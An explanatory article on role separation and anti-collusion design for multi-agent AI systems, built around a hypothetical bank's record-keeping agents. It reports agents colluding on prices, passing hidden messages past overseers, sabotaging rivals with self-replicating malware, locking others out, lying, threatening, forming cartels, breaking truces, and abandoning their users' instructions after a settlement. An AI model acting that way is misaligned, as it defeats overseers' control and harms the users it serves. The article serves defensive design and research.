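# Role separation and limits on coordination in multi-agent AI systems with conflicting goals

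## Background: agents with opposed goals and the two ways they fail

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that share a setting and affect one another's work. Some of these agents serve people who want different things. For example, a buyer's agent may deal with a seller's, or two departments of one firm may each run an agent with its own targets. Such agents may obstruct and sabotage one another, or make deals at the expense of the people they serve. Designers guard against both dangers by separating roles, so that each agent has a narrow job and only the powers it needs for that job, and by limiting what the agents can tell one another and agree on. Both methods predate AI. Firms bar the clerk who requests a payment from approving it, and competition law bars rival sellers from agreeing on prices.

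### Agents and the people they act for

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and sending messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes an agent from a program that answers a single question by its cycle of planning a step, acting, observing the result and planning again. The model does the planning. Software around the model, which the framework calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions and can hold an action until a human approves it. Other software, called the scaffold, supplies tools, memory and access to other services. A firm can start many agents from one specification, and each runs separately with its own context, meaning its instructions, the messages it has received and the record of its work so far.

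Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report of experiments with Claude models, attributes all differences between agents to context, scaffold and model. Where these match, agents behave more alike than people would. In one trial, 30 agents on the same model were started together to build a game, and 18 of them chose the same name for their code branch. Giving two agents different job titles therefore does little to make them independent. The designer has to vary the model, the instructions, the tools or the connections to other agents.

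An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and an agent usually has more than one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the organisation that deploys the agent, the operator and the end user, whose interests may clash. Someone has to decide whose interests come first, and that decision is not purely technical.

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition that shows what a designer can and cannot set. A system is a tuple ⟨N, S, A, T, O, C, U⟩. N is the set of agents, S the possible states of their environment, A their actions, T the rule by which actions change the state, and O what each agent observes. C specifies which messages are allowed, with C(i, j, t) equal to 1 if agent i may send agent j a message at time t, and 0 otherwise. U gives each agent i its own objective,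 uᵢ. The system as a whole has a separate objective, U_sys, and the definition does not require the agents' objectives to agree with it. A further map assigns each agent a role, and each role has a list of permitted tasks.

Separating roles means choosing that map and those lists, and limiting communication means setting entries of C to 0. Much of the trouble with collusion arises because agents also learn from their observations, which enter through O and are not restricted by C.

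### A bank's record-keeping agents

Suppose a bank uses four agents to manage the records of closed accounts. Suppose also that the law permits deletion five years after an account closes and requires it after seven.

- **Privacy** must delete customer records as early as the law allows.
- **Fraud** must keep them as long as the law allows, because old transactions help investigators.
- **Reviewer** approves or refuses the requests of Privacy and Fraud under a written policy.
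- **Operator** alone can delete a record.

A human records officer oversees all four, and can inspect, stop or overrule any of them.

Between the fifth year and the seventh, Privacy's and Fraud's goals for the same record cannot both be met. The goals are irreconcilable only if, in addition, no accepted authority or bargain has ranked them.

The bank owns every agent, so it can change any of them without anyone else's permission. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement singular governance. Their framework introduces divergent incentives only where agents belong to different organisations, but the bank has created them internally by giving two agents conflicting duties. The bank is also somewhat ahead of ordinary practice. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, they found that many ran several agents but hardly any had deliberately connected agents across business functions.

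### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent AI systems by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal and still fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which have drivers yield to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which have them yield to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. At the bank, Reviewer might mark a request "approved", meaning "subject to a final check", and Operator might read it as an order to delete. Better communication prevents most of these failures, and Hammond and colleagues expect them to become rarer as models improve. They warn that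 conflict and collusion may instead get worse, because in both cases the agents' goals work against the outcome people want.

Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though cooperation would have benefited them. For agents whose goals partly overlap, Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other available outcome would leave at least one agent better off and none worse off. This definition is stricter than everyday usage. Suppose Privacy wants the bank to delete a record in year five and Fraud wants it deleted in year seven. Choosing either date is not conflict, since changing it would help one agent only by hurting the other. Conflict begins when Fraud scatters copies of records where nobody can find them again and Privacy sends Reviewer many duplicate requests, because the archive is then late and unreliable,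 which is worse for both agents.

Conflict of this kind is easy to produce. Hammond and colleagues describe a benchmark in which groups of agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 language models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. Those models are now old, but better planning alone does not remove an agent's incentive to take more than its share. In Anthropic's 2026 trials, agents with incompatible goals went as far as sabotaging one another's work.

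Collusion is cooperation that the agents' principals or overseers do not want. As used here, the term requires neither secrecy nor intent, which cartel law usually looks for. When Reid and colleagues write that agents "collude", they are describing a pattern of behaviour and its effects, not claiming anything about what the agents understand. For example, Privacy and Fraud might each keep losing requests to the other's objections. Fraud then stops objecting to deletions on small accounts, and Privacy stops asking for deletions on large ones. Requests now go through, but holders of large accounts lose the early deletion that Privacy was meant to secure, and holders of small accounts lose evidence they may need if someone has defrauded them. The records officer sees fewer disputes and may well be pleased.

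Collusion can be hard to distinguish from useful cooperation. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) call this the boundary problem in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. For example, Privacy and Fraud might agree to submit their requests in one weekly batch, which everyone at the bank would welcome. To an outside observer, the batching looks much like the carve-up, because in both cases two agents adjust to each other and friction falls. They differ only in whether the principals want them, so a monitor cannot enforce the principals' wishes unless the bank has written them down.

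### Explicit, tacit and covert collusion

In explicit collusion, agents coordinate through open messages. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where every seller had the same costs and tried to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. This is tacit collusion, in which agents coordinate by watching one another's actions rather than exchanging messages. Tacit collusion does not require a language model. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which simple learning algorithms, with no means of communication, learned to charge more than the competitive price. In a study of German petrol stations, margins rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms, though the size of the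 increase is less settled. Reid and colleagues, citing the study's published version of 2024, give roughly 36 per cent where two or three stations competed. Hammond and colleagues, citing a 2020 version, give 28 per cent for markets with two.

Covert, or steganographic, collusion uses messages whose real content the overseer cannot see. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues summarise, one model had to pass a secret to another while an equally capable overseer watched. GPT-2 could not do it, GPT-3.5 succeeded undetected 18 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 26 per cent of the time. Researchers had instructed the models to do this, so the result shows that some models could collude covertly but is little evidence that they would be inclined to. All three models are several generations out of date, and the newer ones did better, so the figures are a poor guide to what current agents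 can do.

The records officer will find an explicit deal between Privacy and Fraud by reading the agents' messages. If the two have simply learned from the request log which objections the other drops, the officer can detect the coordination only from the pattern of requests. If they are hiding the deal inside ordinary messages, a transcript with nothing suspicious in it doesn't rule out a deal.

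Research on cartels suggests when collusion is likely. Idowu and colleagues list the conditions that favour it: a small group that meets repeatedly and can observe one another, clear gains for all, barriers that keep newcomers out, a way to punish a member who cheats, and weak outside supervision. The bank meets several of these, with four agents, thousands of requests, a shared log and no newcomers. It is doubtful that collusion there offers clear gains for all. Sellers all profit from a higher price, whereas Privacy and Fraud want opposite things and can gain from each other only by trading one group of records for another.

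### The design problem

The bank could avoid the conflict by giving both duties to one agent, but it would lose a check. Fraud has a reason to notice when Privacy tries to delete something too early, and Privacy has a reason to notice when Fraud keeps something too long, so the bank does not have to rely on either agent behaving well.

Many proposals for making advanced AI safe set one system to criticise, attack or supervise another. Hammond and colleagues point out that these schemes depend on the systems having different objectives, and that collusion immediately undermines these schemes. They cite the researcher Eric Drexler, who thinks designers can prevent collusion fairly easily by restricting the systems' communication and varying their architecture, training data and objectives. But they respond that very few people have tested this.

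Anthropic's pricing game is evidence against relying only on restricted communication to prevent coordination, at least where agents can watch one another and all profit from the same outcome. Giving agents opposed goals probably helps prevent it, but doesn't guarantee it. In some of Anthropic's trials with incompatible goals, the agents negotiated a settlement in which the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

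Measures that reduce conflict between agents can also encourage collusion. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that agents trained to work under a coordinating agent may learn to defer to other agents in general, which makes them more likely to join in a group's misconduct. Training agents to compete can produce both aggression and collusion. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels with them in a simulated business contest. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

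### Why good agents can make a bad group

For several reasons, the bank cannot conclude that the system is safe just because each of its four agents behaves well when tested alone.

In the simplest case, a faithful agent takes on its principal's disputes. Alignment, in the narrow sense, means that an agent acts on its principal's values and preferences. If the Privacy and Fraud agents are both perfectly aligned with departments that disagree, they will pursue the disagreement, and faster than the departments would. Hammond and colleagues add that even capable, aligned agents with nearly the same objectives can reach disastrous outcomes.

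A group of agents can also lack some safety properties that each agent has. An agent is corrigible if authorised humans can correct it or shut it down. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents which are each corrigible can form a group that is not. Something similar could happen at the bank if the records officer halts Operator and it stops as it should. Reviewer, following its policy, reissues every approved request that has not gone through. When Operator restarts, it carries out those requests and deletes the records, even though no agent has resisted the officer.

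A group may behave as though it had a goal that none of its members has. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of the actor-critic algorithm, a standard design in machine learning. The critic is trained only to predict rewards accurately, and the actor only to act in ways the critic rates highly. Neither aims at the reward, yet together they act to obtain it. In the paper's account, a group counts as a single collective agent when we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. After the carve-up, an observer at the bank might predict the flow of requests better by imagining one agent that wants approvals without argument than by reading the instructions of Privacy and Fraud.

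There is growing evidence that groups of agents fail in ways their individual members do not. In tests, teams of agents behaved less ethically than one model alone, and in the security incidents of 2026, agents coordinated without permission. Huang and colleagues examined 15 such risks in controlled simulations, including tacit price-fixing among sellers, and concluded that safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent them. They also told the agents to behave fairly and not to collude, but this was often not enough. Agents could still settle into exploitative strategies when these benefited them and nothing in the environment stopped them.

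## Finding out whether the goals can be reconciled

Some agents are at odds because their principals want incompatible things, and others only because someone worded their instructions carelessly. Careless wording needs rewriting, which costs far less than separate roles and restricted channels. A designer should therefore diagnose the conflict before dividing any powers. Four checks, in this order, will usually do it:

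1. List the principals and what each of them wants.
2. Look for an outcome that satisfies them all.
3. If there is none, look for a trade that leaves every principal better off than having no agreement.
4. If no trade settles the matter, ask who has the authority to rank the goals, and whether the principals accept it.

A conflict that disappears at the first or second check was a misunderstanding. If the principals agree on a trade, or an accepted authority ranks their goals, the conflict is a trade-off in which somebody gives something up and somebody is responsible for the decision. If all four checks fail, the goals are irreconcilable, and the designer will face the same conflict in every new case until the principals change their minds or an authority steps in.

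### What each check involves

The list covers principals rather than agents because an agent's instructions rarely contain everything its principal wants. In Anthropic's example, a person asks an agent to buy new shoes without stating the size, budget or deadline. A sensible buyer would respect all three, but an agent may follow the literal request at their expense. The designer should therefore write down the reason for each goal next to the goal. This is worth doing even for agents meant to be allies, since Anderson warns that overeager agents could turn subtle mistakes into surprising conflicts in settings that look cooperative.

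The second check is whether every principal would accept at least one of the same available outcomes. If there seems to be no such outcome, the goals may still be compatible, because a principal may accept more than the written instructions suggest, or the designer may have missed an option.

A trade is possible when principals have different priorities in a dispute, because each can give way on what matters less to them and gain on what matters more. They will compare any offer with what would happen without an agreement, so the designer needs to know that outcome too.

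Authority requires both the power to decide and the principals' acceptance of the decision. An overseer who can stop an agent does not necessarily have the authority to decide whose goal matters more. When the principals are separate organisations, there may be nobody with that authority. A buyer and a seller, for example, have no common superior, so they can settle the price only by bargaining.

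### The bank's verdict

At the bank, Privacy's instructions allow only deletion in year five and Fraud's allow only deletion in year seven, so at first no option satisfies both. The designer then asks the two departments why they want these dates. Suppose the privacy department mainly fears a leak and would be content if the bank removed names and addresses in year five, and investigators mostly use old records to recognise patterns of payments, for which they need neither. The dispute over most records was then a misunderstanding, because the bank can remove the names and addresses in year five and delete the rest in year seven.

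Some records are useless to investigators without names. Suppose that these fall into two groups, accounts with a past fraud alert and accounts without one, and that the bank will delete both groups in year six if the departments cannot agree. Each department scores, on its own scale, what a year's change would be worth to it:

| Department | No alert: delete in year 5 instead of 6 | Alert: delete in year 7 instead of 6 | Total |
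|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Fraud | −1 | +4 | +3 |

Both departments gain by making both changes. Their points don't have to be on a common scale, because each department compares only its own gains with its own losses.

This trade resembles the carve-up of small and large accounts, but the departments make it themselves, openly, and can defend it to the records officer. Agents may usefully propose such trades, but their principals have to approve them. The officer should also ask whom the trade harms, since innocent customers with an old alert will wait longer for their records to be deleted and took no part in the bargain.

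Now suppose that some customers with an old alert have asked the bank to erase their data early. The privacy department considers these requests binding, the fraud department considers the records indispensable, and neither will compromise, so someone has to rank the goals. The records officer can overrule all four agents but not the two departments. The board could decide, and if both departments accept its ruling, the conflict becomes a trade-off that the board is responsible for.

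Until the board rules, this is a standing conflict that will arise between Privacy and Fraud in every such request. The bank should design for it even if it expects a ruling soon, because the question will come up again with new kinds of record. It will also need a deadlock rule for requests that arrive before the ruling.

### Why a vote does not settle a standing conflict

It would be quicker to let the agents vote. A vote between Privacy and Fraud is a tie, and if Reviewer gets the casting vote, whoever wrote Reviewer's instructions has decided the matter in advance. Adding voters can make things worse. Suppose three departments must choose which of three archives the bank clears first, and rank them as follows:

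| Department | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Cards | Loans | Savings |
| Fraud | Loans | Savings | Cards |
| Legal | Savings | Cards | Loans |

Privacy and Legal prefer cards to loans, so cards beat loans by two votes to one. Loans beat savings, because Privacy and Fraud prefer them. But savings beat cards, because Fraud and Legal prefer them. Whichever archive the bank picks, a majority would rather have a different one. If the bank votes on two archives and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes determines the result, so an agent whose only role is to schedule the votes could choose the outcome. Starting with cards against loans gives savings, starting with loans against savings gives cards, and starting with savings against cards gives loans.

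The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow later asked whether any other rule would do better. In Arrow's framework, which Morreau (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, sets out, a rule takes each person's ranking of the options, with ties allowed, and produces one ranking for the group. Arrow wanted the rule to meet five conditions:

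- *Unrestricted Domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social Ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- *Non-Dictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group ranking must always follow.
- *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*: the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.

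Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and at least two people. Majority voting on pairs fails Social Ordering, as the three archives show.

The theorem suits the designer's position well, because Arrow was looking for a rule that people could adopt before anyone knew their preferences. A bank that writes a voting rule into its software also has to choose the rule before it knows the preferences. Scholars disagree about what follows from the theorem. Some, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, while others reply that no one can reasonably demand all five conditions at once.

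Giving up one of Arrow's conditions is often sensible. For instance, cycles cannot arise when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from that voter's favourite. Morreau points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (2025) that Condorcet's three rankings do not fit this pattern on any line. Preferences over deletion dates probably do, so the departments could vote on a date without producing a cycle. Appointing an owner is, in effect, a deliberate choice to give up Non-Dictatorship for one question.

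A vote can settle a conflict if the principals have agreed beforehand to be bound by it. The voting rule then counts as the accepted authority under the fourth check. Without that agreement, the conflict remains after the vote, because the losing department still wants the same thing and its agent will pursue the same instructions at the next opportunity.

### Why an average does not settle it either

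Averaging people's scores takes account of how strongly they feel, which voting does not, but the result depends on the scale each of them uses. Suppose the privacy department gives deletion in year five 10 points and deletion in year seven none, while the fraud department gives them 0 and 8. Year five wins by 10 points to 8. If the fraud department had scored out of 100 instead of 10, its 8 would have been an 80 and year seven would have won, even though both departments' preferences were the same.

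Arrow left strengths of preference out of his framework because, even if they could be measured, he saw no way to say how much stronger one person's preference must be to outweigh another's opposite preference. Morreau notes that there are ways around this. People can grade the options instead of only ranking them, and Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to cover measured utilities and different assumptions about comparing them between people. A bank could use such a method if both departments agreed on what a point means. But to do that, they would have to agree how much fraud prevention a given amount of privacy is worth, which is most of what they were arguing about.

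### Goals with no common measure

Even if the board makes the decision, so that there is only one set of preferences to consult, it may be unable to rank the goals. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Some use the word more loosely, for options that people can rank but not measure. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, illustrate the first sense with an example from Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong too.

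Ruth Chang calls this the small improvement argument. At the bank, let A be deleting a contested record in year five and B be keeping it until year seven. Let A+ be the same as A, except that the customer also receives written confirmation, which is a small improvement. The argument then runs:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good, since otherwise A+ would be better than B.

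Some critics of this argument think that such options do have a ranking, but we lack the knowledge to find it. Others, including John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness. "Better" has borderline cases, just as "bald" does, so one option is better than, worse than or equal to the other, but it is indeterminate which. Broome also argues that vagueness and incommensurability cannot exist together, but this argument depends on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples. Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but thinks we can still compare them through a fourth relation, being "on a par". For example, Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in such different fields that neither was more creative than the other, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal.

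Each view suggests a different next step for the board. If the board lacks knowledge, it can find out how often seven-year-old records have actually solved a case. If "better" is vague here, it can define the term more precisely in its policy. If the options are on a par, further study will not show that one is better, and the board should choose one and record why.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity, which Andersson and Hsieh also describe, gives the least reason to expect that discussion will end the dispute. On that account, two options are on a par when it is rational to prefer either one to the other. Two departments could then disagree indefinitely without either making a mistake. The fourth check therefore requires someone with the authority to choose, but that person need not prove the choice correct.

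### Training agents to negotiate

Agents may still find agreements that their principals overlooked, and there is some evidence that training makes them better at it. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-14B, by having it negotiate with a frozen copy of itself. They used another model to write 1,100 dilemmas, ranging from who should get a hospital's last ventilator to what to do about a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas. They also prepared 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one devoted to minimising cost and another to quality.

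In each round of training, the two copies received a dilemma and a pair of personas. They had up to seven turns each to agree on a concrete plan, and an outside model judged whether they had done so. If they had, the trained copy wrote up the solution and the judge scored it from 0 to 5 for "collective agency", a standard that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Failure to agree scored zero. The researchers ran each dilemma eight times and compared every score rᵢ with the others in its group:

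Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

std(r) is the standard deviation of the eight scores, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive Âᵢ made the words of that conversation more likely, and a negative one made them less likely. The adjustment applied to the dialogue but not to the final write-up, so the model was learning to negotiate rather than to summarise.

During training, the share of negotiations on evaluation tasks that ended in agreement rose from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the average number of turns fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. The worst scores improved far more than the best, which suggests that training mainly made the model more reliable. On 100 new conflicts, a separate judge preferred the trained model's resolutions to the original model's in 57 or 63 per cent of decided comparisons, depending on how the models generated text.

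Perhaps the most useful result comes from a third version, which Anantaprayoon and colleagues trained on the same standard but without negotiation. Its resolutions won only about 40 per cent of comparisons with the original model's. Its proposals tended to fit the standard but were impractical. Teaching a model good values, at least by this method, did not teach it to settle disputes and may have made it worse at doing so.

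This supports trying negotiation before declaring a standing conflict. However, the researchers measured agreement, not how far each solution met both personas' objectives, and they acknowledge that quicker agreement may mean premature compromise. Models did all the judging, and only two agents took part, both from the same model. The researchers also did not test which part of the training produced the improvement.

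The scoring also makes it harder to diagnose conflicts that cannot be settled. Every failure to agree earned zero, so the model had no incentive to report such a conflict.

One of their examples shows that an agreement can leave the underlying conflict unresolved. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison, and one persona defends confidentiality while the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model recommended guiding the client towards a voluntary confession to the authorities. This is sensible advice, and the judge preferred it, but if the client refuses, the therapist must still choose between confidentiality and justice for the prisoner. Anantaprayoon and colleagues recommend using such systems to support decisions for which people remain responsible.

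### Three agents and one program

Anthropic tested how agents handle incompatible goals when nobody has pointed out the conflict to them. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model worked on separate virtual machines, and a fourth machine held a Python program. Anthropic told one agent to convert the program to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model it tested.

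Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents used increasingly aggressive self-replicating malware to protect their own versions and sabotage their rivals'. Some disguised what they were doing. An agent running on Mythos Preview considered locking the others out. It noted that this might harm real colleagues, but weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

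Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended in force if one agent shut the others out, in passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed to a resolution, whether by standing down or in some other way. The rest were still unsettled after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce and 2 per cent in one of the other three endings. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly finished within two hours.

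The truce figure for Mythos 5 is somewhat inflated because Anthropic counted some episodes in which one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. The Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace. Anthropic concludes that being better at carrying out a task does not make agents better at coordinating, and can lead them to resort to force sooner.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, cautions that the percentages show how a conflict may unfold once it exists, not how often one will arise, because the researchers created the conflict and gave the agents unusually wide powers over the machines. All the agents were Claude models, and those in each episode were copies of the same model. Agents from different companies might find it harder to recognise one another's motives.

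### A truce that failed the users

In many of the truces, the agents behaved much as a designer would hope. They apologised, removed their malicious code, explained that they had received conflicting instructions and asked for a human to intervene. In effect, they had found that the goals were incompatible and that no agent had the authority to rank them.

Several groups of Mythos 5 agents instead agreed to build the program in all three languages, measure each version's performance and keep the winner. The Rust agent proposed this partly because Rust would probably win. It reasoned that the test was fair in principle and that it should avoid appearing to choose measurements that favored it. After Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents gave up control of the program and abandoned their users' requests.

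This was a success by the agents' own standards, since the sabotage stopped and one working version remained, but it was a failure for two of the three users. A user may have wanted Go because the rest of the firm's software is in Go, in which case speed would not matter. Or perhaps all three users would have been happy with the fastest version, and the tournament was a good way to resolve a misunderstanding. The agents could have found out which was true only by asking the users.

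*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* says the failure happened because the power to accept a result passed from the users to the agents. It recommends that rules outside the agents' control settle who may change a goal, who may stop the work and who decides that the work is finished. It also says that a coordinator with real control could have prevented the fight by choosing one language before the work began. Under the four checks, that coordinator would have been the owner of the trade-off.

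The bank can apply the same reasoning to Privacy and Fraud. The two agents may agree on the weekly batch themselves, because neither department loses anything it asked for. They should not be allowed to agree that whichever agent made fewer errors last month decides what happens to contested records. That rule would be simple and would end the conflict over the archive, but one department would lose under a rule it never accepted. Reviewer should therefore refuse any settlement in which an agent gives up part of its department's goal, unless the department has approved it.

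Even an approved settlement may not last. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a simulated vending-machine business in which the model Claude Opus 5 broke truces while setting a record for the test. A simulation is weak evidence about a real business, but the bank would be unwise to rely on the agents' word alone after the departments reach a settlement.

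## Dividing the work so that no agent can act alone

If nobody can settle the conflict, the bank's two agents will go on pursuing opposite goals. The bank can still prevent either from getting its way alone by requiring several agents with different duties to take part in a deletion. This is called separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it. It is easy to get wrong, because a system can have four agents with different job titles and still let one of them do everything.

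### Two keys, or a team of k

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists "separation of privilege" among its design principles for computer security. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the two keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The passage, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005), credits R. Needham with the observation in 1973.

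An AI agent can misread a date, obey a malicious instruction hidden in a document, or favour its own department over the rules. Requiring a second agent's approval helps in each case, but only if whatever misled the first agent doesn't also mislead the second. That is doubtful if both run on the same model.

David Clark and David Wilson argued in 1987 that most firms care more about whether their records are true than about whether they stay secret, according to *Commercial Security*, a university summary of their argument. One safeguard is separation of function, which bars anyone from carrying out certain functions, or sequences of functions, alone. A firm can also check its ledgers against the physical world by counting its stock and money.

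A designer also has to decide how to word the requirement. Li and Wang's *Beyond Separation of Duty* distinguishes the high-level policy from the rules that enforce it. A separation-of-duty policy requires at least k users for a task, without specifying the steps. For the bank, the policy might be "at least two agents must take part in any deletion". That policy still applies if engineers rearrange the steps or add a new way to delete, whereas a rule about who may click the third button might not.

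Li and Wang point out a weakness in such a policy, which is that it sets the number of people who take part but not their qualifications. If k = 2 were the only requirement, two copies of Privacy would satisfy it. The bank should therefore require at least two agents, one of which answers to neither department.

### Separation that depends on history

In static separation, each party's role is permanent. Privacy never approves anything and Reviewer never requests anything, so an inspector can confirm the separation by reading the list of permissions.

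The history-dependent form, usually called dynamic, is more flexible. A clerk may prepare payment vouchers on some occasions and issue cheques on others, but may not issue a cheque for a voucher they prepared. The software has to record who did what to each voucher, so an inspector can no longer check the policy from the list of permissions alone. Nash and Poland describe a dynamic policy that real businesses used. They also examine a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which separated duties sensibly but satisfied neither the official TCSEC criteria for secure computers nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

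Dynamic separation would let the bank run a pool of general-purpose agents, any of which could make or approve requests, as long as none approved its own. But then the bank has to decide what counts as the same agent. It can start ten agents from one specification, and a rule that compares only their names would let one copy approve another's request, so the history should also record each agent's specification and owner. Static separation is simpler, and the bank has so few roles that it would gain little from dynamic separation.

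### Proposing, approving, executing and auditing

Most designs divide the work into four jobs. At the bank, Privacy and Fraud propose actions, Reviewer approves or refuses them, Operator executes them, and the records officer audits the results. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) divides approval further. In its model for company IT systems, one layer decides whether an action may go ahead, another issues the authorisation, and a checkpoint verifies it before the action proceeds. The layer that can produce valid authorisations therefore does not decide who receives them. The book is conceptual and reports no experiments.

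Whoever proposes an action must not approve it, because the approval would add no independent check. The auditor must not have proposed, approved or executed anything under audit, and the agents under audit must not be able to alter the log. Following Clark and Wilson, the records officer should also count the records left in the archive, because a deletion that bypassed Operator would not appear in Operator's log.

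An executor with any discretion can bypass the proposer and approver, however carefully they behave. Execution should therefore be left to a simple program that acts only when it finds a valid request and approval. The approver should not be able to execute either, because it could then act without a request.

### Finding the smallest group that can act

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, provide a way to check whether a system really divides authority. They call each participant a principal, following Saltzer and Schroeder, who defined a principal as the entity that receives authorisations. In that sense Privacy is a principal as well as acting for one, so "participant" is clearer here. The method has four steps:

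1. Describe an outcome as a finished result, such as "the record is gone", not as a step towards it.
2. List every participant, human or AI, that has any authority bearing on it.
3. Find each set of participants that could bring the outcome about under the system's rules, by any route.
4. Remove from each set anyone it does not need. What remains is a minimal coalition: a set that can bring about the outcome and from which no member can be removed.

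The size of the smallest minimal coalition is the minimum number of participants who must cooperate to produce a given outcome. If it is one, the system has no separation for that outcome, even if it formally assigns participants different roles.

Suppose first that Operator is an AI agent that can delete without checking anything. Its instructions tell it to wait for Reviewer, but nothing else stops it from going ahead, so the minimal coalition is Operator alone.

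Suppose the bank replaces Operator with a fixed program that deletes a record only if Privacy requests the deletion and Reviewer approves it. The program makes no decisions, so it doesn't count as a participant, and a deletion takes two agents. The bank must still ask who can change the program. An engineer who can rewrite it without review is a minimal coalition of one. So is the records officer, if the power to overrule the agents includes ordering a deletion. To prevent that, the bank can let the officer stop deletions alone but require a second person's agreement to order one.

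Finally, suppose Fraud must also consent. A deletion now requires three agents, and Fraud has to act against its own goal. This makes an improper early deletion less likely than the number of agents alone suggests, although Fraud might still consent as part of a trade, as in the division of small and large accounts.

### The price of a third key

Fraud can now block every deletion. In general, a group can block an outcome if it includes at least one member of every minimal coalition. The table applies this rule to the three designs and to a fourth, in which Privacy's request needs consent from either Reviewer or Fraud.

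| Design | Smallest groups that can delete | Smallest groups that can prevent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Operator checks nothing | Operator | Operator |
| Privacy requests, Reviewer approves | Privacy + Reviewer | Privacy; Reviewer |
| Fraud must also consent | Privacy + Reviewer + Fraud | Privacy; Reviewer; Fraud |
| Privacy requests, Reviewer or Fraud consents | Privacy + Reviewer; Privacy + Fraud | Privacy; Reviewer + Fraud |

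The right-hand column matters because the law requires deletion after seven years. In the third design, Fraud can keep a record past that date by withholding consent, so Fraud is a minimal coalition of one for the outcome "the bank keeps a record illegally". Each key the bank adds against early deletion lets one more agent cause illegal retention by itself. The fourth design removes Fraud's veto, but lets Privacy take each request to whichever of the two is more lenient.

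The bank should therefore calculate coalitions for both outcomes and decide which outcome is worse at each age of a record. Between the fifth and seventh years, early deletion is the irreversible mistake, so Fraud's consent is worth requiring. At seven years, the program can stop requiring it. Reviewer and Privacy would still each have a veto, so the bank also needs a rule for breaking deadlocks.

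### Measuring authority in working systems

Chen and colleagues scale the calculation up by fixing a list of n outcomes and computing three numbers for a system. The first is the share of outcomes that the system can bring about at all. The second is the average size of the smallest coalition over the outcomes it can bring about. The third is a score for each participant p:

a(p) = (1/n) Σ 1/d(p, x)

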